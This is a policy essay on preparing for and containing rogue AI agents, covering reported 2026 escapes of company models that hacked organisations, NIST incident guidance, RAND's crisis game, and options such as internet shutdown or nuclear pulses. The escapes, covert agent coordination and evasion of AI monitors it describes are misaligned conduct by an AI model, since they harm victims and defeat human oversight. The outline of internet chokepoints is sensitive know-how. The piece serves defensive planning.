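A government could test this by turning off the AI in one department for a week each year. If the staff could not cope, R for that department would have to include the time needed to train them, which might be years. The department could then start training people while the AI was still doing the job.

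Such drills would cost money and interrupt useful work, and organisations that kept human staff in reserve would face the competitive pressure Christiano describes. A rule covering all of a country's banks would therefore be easier to keep than one bank's promise to employ people it seldom needs. International competition would still be a problem.

### Stopping escaped agents early

An open struggle might begin with agents that a company could have stopped in the first hour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations during the summer of 2026. Johnson adds that many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

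In October the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" as the government's term for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break their operator's limits. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

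Several of the practices would have helped in July. The agencies advise companies to use computer systems only once where possible and to restrict how agents communicate. These measures would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to build a message board. The agencies also advise companies to decide in advance how serious different events are and how to respond, and to have software enforce those responses automatically. Such a rule could have stopped the test on 27 June. Checking and strengthening containment before restarting, which they also advise, might have prevented the new message board of 8 July.

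NIST and its partners also tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes, which is a better starting point than treating each escape as a freak event. They single out any channel through which an agent could copy a model or run one unmonitored, since a copy outside the company would be much harder to switch off.

The guidance is voluntary. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies wrote it mainly for companies whose agents might escape, so it offers less help to a company in Hugging Face's position. They do advise developers to set up a channel for victims to report incidents, which could have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had attacked it.

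The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AIs. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies now do almost exactly that, because their agents produce too much data for people to read. Human reviewers could read a random sample and everything that sets off an alarm. This would not always catch a careful AI, but the AI could not know which of its messages a person would see.

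### Deciding before the crisis

R includes the time people spend deciding. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for comprehensive emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments also hold regular drills and agree on triggers. Unlike an analyst's indicators, these are events that would automatically put a plan into effect.

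If a government would need six days to decide on a shutdown and two to carry it out, a trigger could cut R from eight days to two. It would also produce false alarms, which officials would have to accept in advance. The plan would need a named person with authority to start it, since the agencies that deal with cyberattacks, power cuts and foreign governments could each assume another was in charge.

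### Rehearsing an open struggle

RAND has simulated such a crisis in a two-hour game called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game with 50 players in total, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. All the players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council.

The game begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents are acting on their own, spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories. The agents have not said what they want.

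The players' responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to move forces to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government could hardly share sensitive information with China while preparing to fight it, so blaming the wrong attacker for a week could do more damage than doing nothing for that time.

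Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, and the players called these "no-regret" responses. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots. A government could start these measures before attribution, and so begin part of R before D.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were vulnerable or who could turn them off. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad. The players wanted shutdown switches and manual backups. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, because an AI that controlled a machine's software could disable a software switch.

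They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a channel to the Chinese government that both sides had already used. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the phone and internet systems they would need to organise anything. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

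A game like this shows what experienced people would ask for, but not whether it would work. RAND's designers also solved the hardest problem, identifying the attacker, for the players by telling them after a week that AI agents were responsible. In July OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the attackers, even though it had the records. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which the players may have some of the abilities they asked for.

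### Stopping an AI that has spread everywhere

Some of the players brainstormed responses as extreme as electromagnetic weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks whether such measures could work against an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintainers, and threatens people on a huge scale. He considers only options that might have a global effect and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

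| Option | Purpose | Main doubt | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics the AI runs on | Buildings may shield the computers | Ruined power grids, and possibly nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating | There is no central switch, and the AI may find other routes | Severe damage to the economy, public safety and military communications |
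| "Digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up computing power | Starve the AI of resources | The AI may defeat them | Software that people might be unable to remove afterwards |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Find and delete the AI's copies | Restrictions that keep it safe may leave it too weak | A second AI that could escape control |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can destroy electronics. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and the AI's data centres might have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the pulse might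 cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also cut off electricity to hospitals and could cripple the computers people needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of a nuclear war.

The internet is hard to shut down because its designers built it to survive the loss of many of its parts. One way to make most of it unreachable would be to have the main backbone companies stop telling other networks how to reach them. But all or nearly all of those companies would have to act together, and many are outside the United States.

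The system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all twelve switched off their servers, stored copies of the address list would keep many connections working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses could still use them.

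Governments could also disconnect the physical cables. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, so governments could not cut every connection. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would remain. All of these methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and they would have to organise that search without the internet.

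Software that fights the AI would do less damage than the other options. A hunter/killer AI might also have more computing power, since people could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines. But nobody has built such a system, and it would have to be powerful enough to win yet remain under human control. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the others, but calls them highly speculative.

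He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with one another before a crisis. This conclusion follows from the case he chose, in which the AI has already spread everywhere. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be better when people know where the AI is. To use local measures, governments would need to know where the most powerful chips are. They could monitor shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location, but they would have to set up these systems years in advance.

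Even an extreme response can come too late. In a game based on *AI 2027*, according to one participant's account, the players shut down servers worldwide and still judged that they had lost. A real shutdown on that scale could fail because the AI no longer needed those servers, or because people could not feed themselves without the systems they had turned off. In the second case, the shutdown itself would bring the point of no return closer.

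### Whether a failure changes anything

If an AI tries to take power too early and fails, people gain time only if they act on the warning. Researchers have set out what a warning shot needs to succeed, and they grade possible ones as pass, uncertain or fail on each requirement. The table applies most of their criteria to the July attack. Its grades are open to argument, and people who followed the story closely may find the attack more shocking than the general public did.

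| Criterion | The July attack | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Timely: people can still prevent something worse | The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and staff could turn them off | Pass |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Nobody lost power, water or money, and few people had heard of the victim | Fail |
| Sudden: people experience a single shocking moment | The attack took days, but the details came out over weeks | Uncertain |
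| Unexpected: it makes people reconsider their beliefs | It surprised much of the public, but specialists had predicted such behaviour | Uncertain |
| Attributable: people believe AI was responsible | OpenAI confirmed that its own agents did it | Pass |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | OpenAI delayed some training, but development continued | Uncertain |
| Response available: a workable policy is ready | The government's guidance came 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure and is voluntary | Uncertain |

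Attribution is usually the hardest criterion to meet, but it was fully met in July. A cyberattack on Minnesota water utilities the same month had effects that were easier for ordinary people to understand, but it was unclear whether AI had played any part. A warning shot with both clear attribution and easily understood effects, such as an AI cutting off a city's water and its developer admitting it, would be far more likely to change policy.

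People who were angry about the attack could also conclude that they need more AI for defence, the opposite of the conclusion hoped for in the framework. After the espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities hackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence. The same argument applies to July, when many companies had good reason to want a strong AI to protect them from other people's agents. The argument may be correct, but if every attack leads to more AI in more networks, a failed attempt could leave the next AI in a stronger position.

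Repeated incidents could make people less alarmed. If there really were hundreds of escapes in the summer, the next one may get only a few lines in the technology news. Repeated incidents could also establish a pattern that one company could not blame on bad luck. The effect depends partly on who counts the incidents and how much they publish. CyberScoop has reported on a bill to create a federal body that would investigate hacks by AI, much as aviation regulators investigate crashes. Its investigators could learn from near-misses as well as disasters, so people could make changes before anyone died.

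The American government published its guidance 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which also gives a rough idea of how fast it can respond to a failed attempt when nobody is in immediate danger. It could act faster in an emergency. But if developers release a stronger model every few months, advice that takes three months to publish may reach companies that have already moved on to the next model.

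### Defences that get in each other's way

Measures that make one kind of attempt harder can make people more vulnerable to another. Deterrence between states depends on credible threats of sabotage, but the players in RAND's game wanted the American and Chinese governments to trust each other enough to share information within days. The two governments probably would not have that trust if one had just attacked the other's data centres.

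The order in which people use their defences matters too. Vermeer suggests combining the global options by using AI tools first, then shutting down the internet, and setting off nuclear explosions only as a last resort. Cutting the connections first would stop a hunter/killer AI from reaching the machines where the rogue AI was hiding, and using the explosions first might destroy the data centres the hunter/killer AI ran in.

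An automatic shutdown is useful against an AI that does not know what triggers it. An AI that does know could set off the shutdown deliberately, perhaps to disable the AI systems guarding a power grid shortly before attacking the grid. People could reduce this risk by making the shutdown local, so that an alarm in one network turns off the agents there and leaves the AI systems defending other networks running.

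The hardest choice is whether to turn off every AI or keep some to help with the defence. In all four runs of RAND's game, at least some players argued that people would need AI to defend against attacks by AI. Let q be the chance that a defending AI shares the attacker's goal, g the good it would do if it were loyal, and l the harm it would do if it were not. Keeping it makes sense only if

(1 − q) × g > q × l, or q < g/(g + l)

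If a disloyal AI defender would do four times as much harm as a loyal one would do good, people should keep it only if they think there is less than a 20 per cent chance that it is disloyal. A copy of the attacking model would almost certainly fail that test, and another model from the same company might too. An older, weaker model from a different developer might pass because it could stand to lose if the attacker took power, like a ruler's guard that would lose from a coup. But people would have to choose that model and keep it on isolated machines before the crisis began, because after that they could not be sure the attacker had not reached it.
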